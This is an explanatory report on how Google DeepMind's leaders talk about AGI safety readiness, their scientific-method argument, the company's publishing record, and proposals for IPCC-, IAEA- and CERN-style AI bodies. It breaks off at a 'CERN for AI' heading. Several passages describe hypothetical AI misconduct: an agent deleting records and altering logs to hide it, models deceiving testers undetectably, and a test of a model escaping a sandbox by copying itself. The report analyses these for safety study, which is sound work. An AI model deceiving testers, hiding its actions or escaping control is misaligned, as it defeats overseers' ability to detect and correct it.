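# Google DeepMind leaders' public statements on AGI safety readiness, and the company's record

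## Who speaks for Google DeepMind, and three meanings of readiness

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. It develops the Gemini models, which run Google's chatbot and the AI answers in its search engine. Its long-term aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. Its leaders, who run one of the few companies competing to build such a machine, say that it is near, that it could do enormous good, and that people have a lot to get right before it arrives.

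### The company

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Suleyman has since left and runs Microsoft's AI business. Google bought the laboratory in 2014 for an estimated $650 million, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*. DeepMind first became known for programs that play games. Its early program DQN learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen's pixels and an instruction to maximise the score, according to Google DeepMind's website. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind later developed AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

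Google also had a second AI laboratory, Google Brain, which started in 2011. In 2017 it invented the Transformer, the neural network design under almost every large language model since. According to *Ντέμης Χασάμπης*, a Greek profile of Hassabis by Dnews, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 still caught Google unprepared, and in 2023 Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind under Hassabis.

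In the merger announcement, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave two reasons for the new unit: it would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" and help Google build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". The announcement (Pichai and Hassabis, *Google DeepMind*) does not discuss whether one aim might get in the way of the other, which has been the subject of much of the argument about the company since then.

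### The speakers

Pichai is chief executive of both Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu has run Google DeepMind day to day since August 2026. He joined DeepMind in 2012, started its deep learning team, and now oversees the Gemini models, the research behind them and the Gemini app. He reports to Pichai as a senior vice president and does not have Hassabis's former title of chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

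Hassabis led the laboratory until then. He handed over daily management to concentrate on AGI strategy and science, and is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He also leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. According to the memos in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which he and Pichai sent to staff about the change, he kept an advisory role on models and research. Some articles written after August 2026 still call him chief executive.

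Legg is Google DeepMind's Chief AGI Scientist. James Manyika is president of research, labs, technology and society at its parent company, Google. In September 2026, Legg, Hassabis and Manyika became the three directors of the DeepMind Institute, a new platform for essays about AGI, with Legg as managing editor (titles from Constantin (2026), *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

Two researchers speak for the safety work. Rohin Shah leads the AGI safety and alignment team. Anca Dragan directs AI safety and alignment and is also an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in late August that Google was moving a separate group of about 90 people who work on AI responsibility out of the laboratory and into its global affairs division, closer to the company's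 lobbyists. Some employees feared that the group would lose independence there.

### What they mean by AGI

Hassabis sets a very high bar for AGI. In an interview that CMSWire published, the interviewer passed on a suggestion from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that because the term is poorly defined, perhaps everyone should agree that AGI has already come and gone, and talk about superintelligence instead. Hassabis rejected this, saying AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain". He meant a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, "and I mean all", including the creativity of the scientists and artists whom people most admire. On this definition, a machine that proves a famous conjecture would not qualify unless it could also come up with such a conjecture.

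Legg has long used a lower threshold, which he calls minimal AGI. Video Highlight's *The arrival of AGI*, a summary of a podcast interview with him, describes this as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks that most people can do. A program that could fill in a tax return, plan a journey, learn a new card game and do everything else an ordinary adult does with their head, about as well as that adult, would meet Legg's definition, but it would meet Hassabis's only if it could also have the kind of ideas that start a new branch of science. So two people can name the same year for AGI and be predicting different events, or name years a decade apart without disagreeing.

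When the DeepMind Institute opened, its three directors signed a launch essay that adopts the demanding version of AGI, a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. They wrote that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks and that they expected the gaps to close soon. Legg told the *Financial Times* at the time that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, as Constantin reports. Kavukcuoglu calls AGI the laboratory's guiding ambition and concedes that it has no universally agreed definition (Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*). In an April 2025 paper, the laboratory's safety researchers chose another threshold, a system that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

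Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably act as its developers intend. It is difficult because developers train a system on the behaviour they can observe, and a system can behave well under observation without having the aims they wanted. Bilal Chughtai worked on alignment at Google DeepMind until he resigned in 2026. In a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Now, A Google AI Researcher Quits*, he called the present understanding of how to train systems that "deeply want what we want" extremely rudimentary.

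Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm that its developer did not intend, such as when a criminal gets a chatbot to write software for breaking into a hospital's records. The safety researchers distinguish this from misalignment, in which the AI system itself knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. An AI agent that manages the hospital's records would be misaligned if it deleted some of them for its own reasons and altered the logs to hide it, but merely faulty if it deleted them by accident.

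Misuse and misalignment require different defences. A developer can use the model itself to help prevent misuse, by training it to refuse malicious requests. If the model may be misaligned, its refusals and its reports about itself are no longer good evidence that it is safe. Legg, Hassabis and Manyika raised both problems in the launch essay. They listed cybersecurity and biological risks, which are largely problems of misuse, as present concerns, and a possible loss of control over self-improving systems as a future one.

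A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, its limits and the safety tests it went through. Outsiders rely heavily on it because the developer runs most of those tests privately. If the card comes out weeks after the model, people use the model for those weeks without that information.

### Three meanings of "ready"

A leader who says the world is not ready for AGI might mean any of three things. As a smaller example, suppose a bank wants to launch an AI assistant that can move its customers' money.

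**Technical readiness** means having methods that would keep the system from causing severe harm, and evidence that they work. The bank is technically ready if its engineers can stop the assistant from paying a fraudster who has hidden instructions in an email, and can show the results of serious attempts to fool it. If they have built a filter but never tested it against attacks, they don't know whether they are ready.

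**Institutional readiness** means having bodies and rules that can test, restrict or slow the technology. In the bank's case, that is a financial regulator with staff who understand the assistant, the right to examine it before launch instead of relying on the bank's own description, and the legal power to order it switched off.

**Societal readiness** is the ability of the economy, public services and the public to absorb the effects of AGI. Suppose a bank's AI assistant works perfectly, the regulator approves it, and the bank closes half its branches. Societal readiness then includes whether the cashiers can find other work and whether an 80-year-old customer who has never owned a smartphone can still draw her pension.

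The bank could satisfy any two of these and fail the third, and the same is true of AGI. A system that did exactly what its developers intended could still put many people out of work. A regulator with sweeping powers would have no grounds to use them if it had no reliable way to detect a model that deceives its testers.

Each kind of readiness also depends on different people. Google's own researchers are among the few people who can improve technical readiness, and Google decides how many of them there are and how long they get before a release. Legislatures create regulators, though companies can press for them or lobby against them. Societal readiness falls mostly to governments, employers and schools. "We are not ready" is therefore an admission about the speaker's own product in the technical sense, but a comment about other people and institutions in the societal sense. An audience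 that mistakes the technical meaning for the societal one will be much less worried than it should be, and a company has some reason to leave the meaning vague.

The leaders do not always make clear which kind of readiness they mean. In July 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's summary, Hassabis argued that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, was advancing faster than society's ability to understand its risks. This could mean that researchers lack tests that would reveal the risks, that officials lack the expertise to read the results, or that the public has not noticed the risks. He called for rigorous testing, industry standards, international coordination and enough time, so he seems to have had institutions chiefly in mind, though institutions can only run tests that somebody has invented. Legg was more clearly talking about technical readiness when he told the *Financial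 Times* that AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls.

The DeepMind Institute opened with essays on all three meanings of readiness. Shah and Dragan wrote about the "chain of thought", the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which people can monitor for signs of scheming and deception. Hassabis contributed a framework for testing frontier models, which he had first published on X in July. Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas evaluated eleven policies for managing economic disruption. Shah and Dragan's essay reveals the most about the state of the technical work, because they urge developers to strive to keep this "window" on a model's reasoning open, which suggests that the safeguard is not secure.

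### Forecasts, advice and commitments

The statements also differ in what listeners can hold the speaker to. In his August 2026 memo, Hassabis told staff he felt AGI was "close at hand". This is a forecast, one of many he and Legg have made. If AGI has still not appeared in 2050, he will have been wrong, and people may trust his next forecast less, but he will not have broken a promise. Since "close at hand" has no date attached, it would be hard to show even that he was wrong.

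Other statements are advice about what people outside the company should do. Hassabis, for example, has proposed an industry-wide standards body for frontier AI. If governments and rival companies ignore the idea, he has failed to persuade them but, again, has not broken a promise. Critics can still fairly ask whether Google acts consistently with his proposal, for instance by offering its own models for outside testing before such a body exists. If it does not, they could fairly accuse it of inconsistency, though not of breaking a promise.

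A commitment concerns what Google itself will do. Kavukcuoglu, who heads the laboratory, came close to making one in an interview with the *Financial Times* published on 30 November 2026. He said that AI models increasingly help to develop their successors and that Google would retain human oversight of this work because of the danger of losing control (Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Google would go against this statement if it let a model design, train and approve the next model with no person checking the work.

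Even here the wording is ambiguous. Mint, reporting the same interview, has Kavukcuoglu saying that human oversight would remain essential. On that wording, he was giving an opinion, which he could still hold if Google did something else. He doesn't explain in either report how many people would do the overseeing, at which stage, or whether they could halt a training run. Without such details, an outsider would struggle to tell whether a promise had been kept.

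It also matters whether the speaker can bind the company. The DeepMind Institute carries a disclaimer that its essays reflect their authors' ideas and "should not be read as Google's official view". That covers Hassabis's essay on a testing framework, although he chairs Google DeepMind and is Alphabet's chief scientist. Readers can take the essay as good evidence of what Hassabis believes, but it does not commit Google to anything.

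Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who resigned over Google DeepMind's contract with the US military, argues in an interview with Shapira, *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, that the contract broke a promise Google made when it bought the laboratory. Whether he is right depends on what Google promised in 2014, to whom, and for how long. Openly withdrawing the promise before acting against it would give Google a defence against the charge of breaking it, but would not do much to answer anyone who had joined the laboratory because of it.

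## Hassabis's call to build AGI by the scientific method

Since late 2022, Hassabis has repeatedly said that developers should study powerful AI systems under controlled conditions before releasing them to the public. He usually calls this using the scientific method, and contrasts it with the Silicon Valley habit of releasing a product first and fixing it later.

### The statements, 2022 to 2026

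Hassabis made an early version of this call in Time's profile *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (12 January 2023). Its writer, Perrigo, later dated the interview to November 2022 (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, 2025). That was a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the warning was not a reaction to the chatbot boom. Hassabis said he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", a reference to an old Facebook motto. He compared many people in the field to experimentalists who don't realise they are holding dangerous material, and said that all of us were the guinea pigs.

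In March 2023, Hassabis said in Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) that developers should use the scientific method to understand a system before deciding when and how to release it, and that they could put safeguards in place beforehand instead of fixing problems afterward. That October, he told an audience in Toronto that AI was "too important a technology" for the usual Silicon Valley approach (Public Policy Forum's *Demis Hassabis on AI at ‘a pivotal moment in human history’* (2023)).

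Between those two talks, on 30 May 2023, Hassabis signed a one-sentence public statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names him among the leaders of the major laboratories who signed. The signatories listed in Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* include Legg, Altman, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible.

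The sentence doesn't say how AI might cause extinction or how to prevent it. This made it easy for people who disagreed about both to sign, but it also meant that signing committed them to very little. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. That is a fair question, since a company that says its product might end the world also implies that the product is extremely powerful. The suspicion fits Hassabis less well than it might fit others. Alan Eustace, who led the Google team that scouted DeepMind in 2013, told Time that from their first conversation Hassabis wanted to understand the technology's long-term implications before it was invented. Eustace is sympathetic to Hassabis, but DeepMind had no chatbot to promote in 2013.

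Hassabis repeated this advice on 19 February 2026, in his keynote at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He said AGI might be five years away and that the main way to make it benefit the world was to use the scientific method to understand what AI systems can do, and to build guardrails and monitoring around them. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026) closely matches the newspaper account in The New Indian Express' *World approaching a 'Threshold Moment' in AI with Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026).

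But his emphasis had shifted since 2022, when he was asking competitors to be more careful than before. In New Delhi he also said that developers must "simultaneously" be bold in using AI for science and medicine. If a company tries to study carefully and move boldly at the same time, somebody has to decide which gives way when the two conflict, and he didn't address that in the speech.

### The argument

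Put together, his statements amount to something like this:

1. AI is an unusually powerful technology, so mistakes with it could be very costly.
2. Nobody, including the developers, understands well how these systems behave.
3. Controlled study reduces that ignorance.
4. Therefore developers should study a system before they release it widely.

The conclusion depends on the unstated assumptions that there is enough time to do the study and that it makes a difference if one company waits while the others don't.

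Hassabis uses "method" in a fairly ordinary sense. In a published dialogue about science, Hassabis and Manyika (2026) describe it as forming hypotheses and running experiments that could prove or disprove them. In a second interview with Time, later in 2023, he described how this might apply to AI. He wanted perhaps hundreds of tests, so that a system that passed them could carry something like the British kitemark, a certificate of quality that the government could approve and consumers would understand. He suggested testing whether a system can deceive people and whether it can copy itself across data centres. If a system failed, its developer would hold it back until the problem was fixed, and might meanwhile study it in a "hardened sandbox", a sealed-off computing environment with strong security.

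A test for self-copying, for example, might start from the hypothesis that a model with a stolen password and a set of programming tools cannot get a working copy of itself running on another company's machines. The testers would build an imitation data centre with no internet connection, tell the model to do its best to escape into it, and let it try hundreds of times. Before starting, they would have to decide what counts as success, including whether it counts if the model moves its files across but can't start them up, or if a person helps with one step. Hassabis said that practical tests needed "really rigorous definitions", and questions like these make such definitions hard to write. People outside the company would also need to repeat the test, because the company has a large financial stake in the result.

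Outside review was the least developed part of the scheme in 2023. Hassabis imagined a government approving the results, but DeepMind's own reviewing body was then an internal committee of members from across the company, chaired by its chief operating officer. When the members disagreed, Time reported, DeepMind's executives made the final decision. That is a sensible way to run a company, but the executives are also the people who most want to release the product.

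The Time interviewer also asked whether any capability would make Hassabis refuse to release Gemini, which was then in development. He said yes, but that it was probably several generations away and that the field did not yet have the benchmarks. He did not specify what result on a deception test would be bad enough to stop a release. A scientist would want to set that threshold before seeing the data, because it is tempting to move it afterwards. Google DeepMind later published thresholds of this sort in its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for testing its strongest models for dangerous capabilities.

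### Do the premises hold?

The claim about AI's power is mostly a prediction. In New Delhi, Hassabis estimated that AGI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, which nobody can check yet. But the argument only requires a reasonable chance of harm that is large and hard to undo. At another session of the same summit, Hassabis named two sources of such harm: individuals or states that repurpose AI systems, and, as AGI gets closer, systems that do not do what their makers expect (Panda (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts artificial general intelligence within 8 yrs*).

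In 2023 Hassabis thought current systems were too weak for this to matter much. He told Axios that that year's chatbots were "somewhat toy demonstrations" and told Time that he wasn't worried about the systems of the time. He could therefore consistently recommend years of study for AGI while releasing chatbots. This argument for exempting current systems gets weaker with every generation, however, and by August 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026).

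The claim that AI systems are poorly understood is much harder to dispute. Hassabis calls the abilities of current models "jagged", meaning that they are very good at some things and very poor at others, and sometimes, he told the summit, both at the same thing. You can safely assume that a person who solves a hard geometry problem can count the corners of a square, but you can't assume this about a language model. Test results are therefore a weaker guide to untested situations for a model than for a person. This weakens the next step of the argument, because the less anyone understands a system, the harder it is to know which experiments to run on it.

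Still, controlled study does teach developers something. For example, DeepMind built the chatbot Sparrow before its merger with Google Brain and studied it at length without releasing it. Hassabis told Time that the team had cut the rate at which Sparrow broke its rules of behaviour from 10% to 1%, and that the difficult part was doing so without making it duller and less useful. That is a big improvement, but at a 1% rate, a chatbot answering a hundred million questions a day would still break its rules a million times a day.

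Some of those million failures would involve requests that no tester had imagined. The best argument for early release is that a developer learns things from millions of users that it would never learn in the laboratory. Hassabis has accepted a related point, telling Time that the chatbot craze had let politicians and the public engage with the latest AI, and that British and American officials were now "pretty up to speed". A company can get some of both benefits by releasing a system to a small group first, then to a larger one, as DeepMind considered doing with a private trial of Sparrow. This is compatible with his argument as long as the company is prepared to stop between stages.

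### Failures that appear only at high capability

Neither laboratory tests nor staged release would reliably catch a failure that appears only when a system is already very capable. Suppose testers check every new model for deception. The early models pass because they are too clumsy to lie convincingly, and many generations later a model passes because it lies too well for the testers to notice. The test results are the same, so if the later model is capable enough to do serious damage, that damage might be the first reliable evidence of the problem.

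DeepMind's early work had no such difficulty. Hassabis told an audience at Stanford, in a conversation published by McDowell (2026), that the company started with games partly because a system can safely practise them many times. For months its first Atari program kept losing at Pong 21–0. This worried Hassabis because the company was running out of money, but it didn't hurt anyone else, and eventually the program won a point and improved from there. If the first failure of an AGI system is one that humanity can't recover from, there will be no chance to improve the system and try again.

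The usual reply is that AI capabilities will grow gradually enough to learn from each stage. Before a model succeeds in deceiving expert testers, an earlier one should try and get caught, and researchers can study it. In their April 2025 paper, Legg and DeepMind's safety researchers make a version of this assumption, that there will be no sudden large jumps in ability.

I think this reply is reasonable but incomplete. Gradual growth would make the warning signs appear in order, but it would not guarantee researchers enough time to understand each one before the next model arrives. Hassabis said in New Delhi that models were becoming more capable "almost week by week". In 2023 he told Time that the field probably had a couple of years, or more, to develop the tests it needed, and that this was "not actually a lot of time". Three years later, in Hindustan Times' *'Future is not yet written'*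 (2026), he warned that frontier AI was advancing faster than people's understanding of it. If he was right both times, growth was gradual and the field still did not learn fast enough from it.

Warning signs may also be hard to recognize. A model's false answer to a tester might be an attempt to deceive or an ordinary mistake, which current models often make.

### A careful company in a race

Sparrow is also the clearest example of competition interfering with the method. DeepMind held it back to work on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing its sources, and Hassabis told Time that it was right to be cautious. After ChatGPT became hugely popular, Google, which already had chatbot technology, rushed to release a competitor. DeepMind never released Sparrow as a separate product, though it used what it had learned from the project. When Axios asked about Google's hurry, Hassabis said,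 "of course, you have to respond to the current dynamics".

According to Telecom Live's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis wanted to keep AI in the lab longer*, Hassabis would have preferred more time in the lab but found himself in a "ferocious, consumer-facing commercial race". At Stanford in 2026, he again called the competition ferocious and worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading labs.

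Google has intensified the race as well as being forced into it by others. Fortune (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 3 model beat its rivals in late 2025 and pushed OpenAI into declaring an internal "code red". In Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby said that people had underestimated Hassabis's competitive background.

Release dates are another sign of the pressure. Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro at its developer conference in May 2026 and promised to ship it the following month. It missed that date, and another in mid-July. Fortune described this as Google falling behind its competitors, and I would not read the delay as evidence of extra caution. If experiments decided when a model was ready, Google could not sensibly have promised a release month before the experiments were finished.

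Hassabis's defenders can argue that restraint by Google alone would achieve little. If Google had kept Gemini in the laboratory, people would have used ChatGPT instead, and one of the more cautious developers would have lost its influence over how the technology develops. This may well be true, but every laboratory can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, they all race. That is presumably why Hassabis's remedies mostly require everyone to act together. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he said that cooperation "has to be international". He has also proposed a research body modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and given conditional support to a pause. These ideas would deal with the problem if governments and companies adopted them, but they give Google little guidance about what to do until then.

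In January 2026 he also told the news site Semafor that shortages of memory chips and other components were limiting progress, and that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast" (Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*).

### How far AlphaFold is a precedent

AlphaFold comes closest to being an example of what Hassabis recommends. It predicts the shapes of proteins, which are chains of small molecules called amino acids. Each chain folds into a complicated shape that largely determines what the protein does. Working out a single shape in the laboratory can take years. DeepMind started on the problem as soon as Hassabis returned from the AlphaGo match in Seoul in 2016, and in the summer of 2022 it published predictions for nearly every known protein.

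The project had an unusually clear standard of success. Scientists had spent decades determining protein shapes by experiment and collecting them in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which held about 170,000 of them, according to Hassabis's Nobel lecture (2024). DeepMind used these as a starting point to train its program. The program's predictions could also be tested independently in CASP, a regular contest in which research groups predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The organisers then compare each prediction with the real shape.

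DeepMind then made the results freely available. The European Bioinformatics Institute hosts about 200 million predicted structures, with confidence scores for each part of each structure. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that some three million researchers had used AlphaFold. In Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, he discussed the ethics of highly capable AI.

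Very little of this transfers easily to Gemini. No database records whether a determined criminal could talk the model into helping him, and nobody can hold a contest that compares the model's behaviour with its true intentions. AlphaFold also does one thing, whereas people can ask Gemini for almost anything. If AlphaFold gets a protein wrong, a biologist wastes some time and perhaps some money. But scientific tools can also be dangerous. Time mentioned researchers who had built an AI system to design drugs and found that it could easily design deadly chemicals instead.

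The bigger difference is commercial. Hassabis said at Stanford that AlphaFold's results could have been worth billions if DeepMind had kept them private, but that giving them away was "obviously the right thing to do" and that persuading Google's executives was an easy discussion. Google deserves credit for this. But AlphaFold wasn't competing with a rival product for Google's search users. The decision to publish it is evidence of how Google behaves when doing the right thing means giving up some hypothetical revenue, but much weaker evidence of how it behaves when caution would mean losing ground to OpenAI.

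CASP's method of blind testing would carry over to frontier models. Outsiders could write the tests, keep them secret until the models are tested, and publish the results. Their measurements would be less precise than those of the CASP organisers, but the developer would no longer be writing and grading its own tests.

### Publishing less

Scientists normally publish their methods and results so that others can find the mistakes. DeepMind published a great deal, and AlphaFold depended on other people's published data. But Hassabis already saw reasons to publish less in 2022. DeepMind's internal ethics board had debated whether to release its research on Chinchilla, which showed how to get more capable models from the same amount of computing power, because less scrupulous companies could use it. He told Time that DeepMind published it anyway partly because "we weren't the only people to know".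 He added that the industry might soon have to publish less openly, because some companies and states were reading everyone's research without contributing any.

On 1 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules for publishing research, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals before publication (Investing.com, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). The embargo applied to work the company considered strategic, and one current researcher said they could not imagine DeepMind publishing the Transformer paper now (Xataka On, *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*). That paper gave OpenAI the basic design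 for its GPT models.

An embargo has a scientific defence of a sort, because publishing a paper that explains how to build a more powerful model speeds up the race that Hassabis wants to slow down. That defence doesn't cover another claim in the *Financial Times* story, that the company had held back research showing Google's models performing worse than others, and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models (Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). There might be a good reason to delay a paper about a rival's security flaw until the rival has fixed it. It's harder to think of one for hiding your own model's poor results, which outsiders would need in order to check whether the study that Hassabis recommends is happening.

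These details come from one newspaper's interviews and may be incomplete, but Hassabis has confirmed the general direction. In January 2026 he told Albergotti that because of commercial pressure some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable. Albergotti had heard from people at other leading laboratories that secrecy makes little difference, since researchers often change jobs and take their ideas with them. Hassabis thought secrecy did slow the field down. He may be right, and a slower field would give safety researchers more time, but they would have less information about the models that other companies are building.

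## Proposals for AI bodies modelled on CERN, the IAEA and the IPCC

Hassabis's remedies depend on cooperation that somebody would have to organise. He usually describes the organisations he wants by comparing them with CERN, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

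Hassabis named all three bodies as models in an interview with the *Guardian* in October 2023, a week before the British government hosted a summit on AI safety. Milmo (2023) reported in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* that Hassabis thought oversight of the industry could start with a body like the IPCC. He also wanted a CERN for AI safety and an equivalent of the IAEA, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. He warned, however, that none of these analogies was "directly applicable" to AI (quoted in Slashdot, *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*, 2023). Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had recently proposed an IPCC for AI, and OpenAI's leaders had suggested something like an IAEA that May.

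In 2023, Hassabis proposed a laboratory modelled on CERN to study AI safety. By April 2025, according to DailyAI's *AGI by 2035?* (2025), he was calling for a CERN-like international hub for research on AGI itself, with an overseer like the IAEA. At Davos in January 2026, he said he had always dreamed of an international laboratory where the best minds would "do the final steps" to AGI together (New Savanna, *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). Google could support a safety laboratory without changing its business, but a laboratory that built AGI would take over the most valuable thing Google is trying to make.

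He has been vaguer about who would decide how people use AGI. In February 2025 he told Axios that people whose lives a technology affects should have a say in its deployment. He later said at Davos that philosophers, social scientists and economists should help work out what people want from AGI. He did not name a body or a voting rule in either answer.

### Four designs from 2023

Three months before the *Guardian* interview, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) treated the subject more carefully. Three of its eleven co-authors worked for Hassabis at Google DeepMind, and the others included Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, who was then at OpenAI. The paper starts from two problems. A dangerous model developed in one country can harm people in others, and countries that compete over AI have a reason to regulate it weakly.

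They list eight jobs that an international body might do, from safety research to controlling the supply of chips, and group them into four possible institutions:

| Institution | Existing models | Main job | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | IPCC | Build expert agreement on benefits and risks | Little research to assess; political interference |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | IAEA; the UN's civil aviation agency | Set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps check that they comply | Slow standard-setting; persuading states to join; deciding which systems to cover |
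| Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries | Buy or build advanced AI and widen access to it | Spreading dangerous abilities; lack of infrastructure and training where people need the most help |
| AI Safety Project | CERN; the ITER fusion experiment | Do technical safety research on a large scale | Getting access to companies' models; taking safety researchers away from them |

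Ho and colleagues don't claim that the four institutions are the best options, and they express doubts about each. Their version of CERN would do safety research, like the one Hassabis described in 2023. Only the Collaborative might build frontier AI, and its main purpose would be to spread the benefits. They suggest more speculatively that a neutral coalition with its own advanced AI could make states less afraid of falling behind. This is more limited than a single laboratory that takes the final steps to AGI on everyone's behalf.

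### An IPCC for AI

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme created the IPCC in 1988. Its legal basis is their decisions and a UN General Assembly resolution. It has no treaty of its own and cannot compel countries to act. The IPCC does no research itself. Volunteer scientists assess published research, and one recent assessment drew on 14,000 papers and had 234 authors from 66 countries, according to Ho and colleagues. Government representatives then review the summary line by line, but their changes must be consistent with the underlying scientific report. Governments that have approved the text find it harder to dispute the science afterwards.

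An AI version of the IPCC would assess claims about what models can do and how dangerous they are. If experts disagreed about whether chatbots help amateurs make a virus, the panel would collect the trials, judge their quality and report how confident people should be in the findings. A health minister could then read the panel's summary instead of choosing between a company's reassurances and a campaigner's warnings.

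The analogy with the IPCC is weakest in the amount of research available to assess. Ho and colleagues point out that there is little research on the risks of advanced AI, and that models that were at the frontier a year ago are already outdated. The IPCC takes more than five years to complete a full assessment. Climate scientists also have their own thermometers and satellites, whereas a panel on AI would depend on tests that companies run privately, and would know least about the newest models. Ho and colleagues think a less formal scientific panel might have to do some of the work because it could move faster.

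The IPCC has a further problem as a model. Hassabis told the *Guardian* that the world had taken too long to respond to climate change and could not afford a similar delay with AI. But the IPCC existed for almost all of that delay, and global carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half since it was founded in 1988. Agreement about the facts was not enough, but it may still be necessary, which would explain why Hassabis proposed a panel as a first step. Ho and colleagues call the aim of such a commission worthwhile in most circumstances, though they doubt that it could always reach a consensus.

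### An IAEA for AI

The IAEA has inspectors and a much firmer legal basis. Its founding statute is a treaty that came into force in 1957, but most of its inspection rights come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to inspections. Inspectors weigh nuclear material, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the operator's accounts. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough to make a bomb, so it knows how large a discrepancy would matter. It cannot punish a country that breaks the rules, but its board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

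Hassabis has proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA to monitor AGI projects. Ho and colleagues describe several levels of monitoring. Under the mildest, countries would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A stricter body would check that each country's regulations met an international standard, as already happens in aviation. The strictest would look for large data centres and inspect them.

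Inspectors can count plutonium because it is a physical substance. A trained model is a computer file, so a thief could copy it and an inspector would find nothing missing. The closest thing to plutonium in AI is the hardware. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and Ho and colleagues think this could make large projects easier to track.

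But AI has no equivalent of the eight kilograms. Nobody knows how much computing power it takes to produce a dangerous model, and the amount is falling. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1 million four years later. An inspectorate that set its threshold by the size of the training run would have to keep lowering it, and would soon have to monitor thousands of organisations.

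The nuclear rules also bind the wrong countries for AI inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states that already had nuclear weapons and does not oblige them to accept full inspections. Two of them, the United States and China, have most of the leading AI laboratories. An AI inspectorate would be of little use unless it could inspect laboratories in both countries.

Critics therefore object that an inspectorate needs a treaty first, and that nobody is close to signing one. Ho and colleagues give reasons to expect a long wait. States worry that others will cheat in secret and that inspectors will take sensitive information home. Negotiators agreed on inspections for chemical weapons only with great difficulty, and failed to agree on them for biological weapons. In the 1980s, Iraq accepted inspections at its declared nuclear sites while working on a bomb at others.

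The IAEA opened more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. Its powers were much weaker then, but it had trained staff and methods ready when states agreed to expand them. Some international bodies operate without a treaty, such as the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Ho and colleagues note that many countries outside it adopt its standards because they see doing so as in their own interest. Ho and colleagues also suggest that states could refuse to import AI from countries without a safety certificate, much as they refuse flights from countries that fail aviation standards.

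That would put real pressure on a small country that wanted to sell AI abroad, but much less on the United States or China, which have large markets at home and make the systems other countries want to buy.

### A CERN for AI

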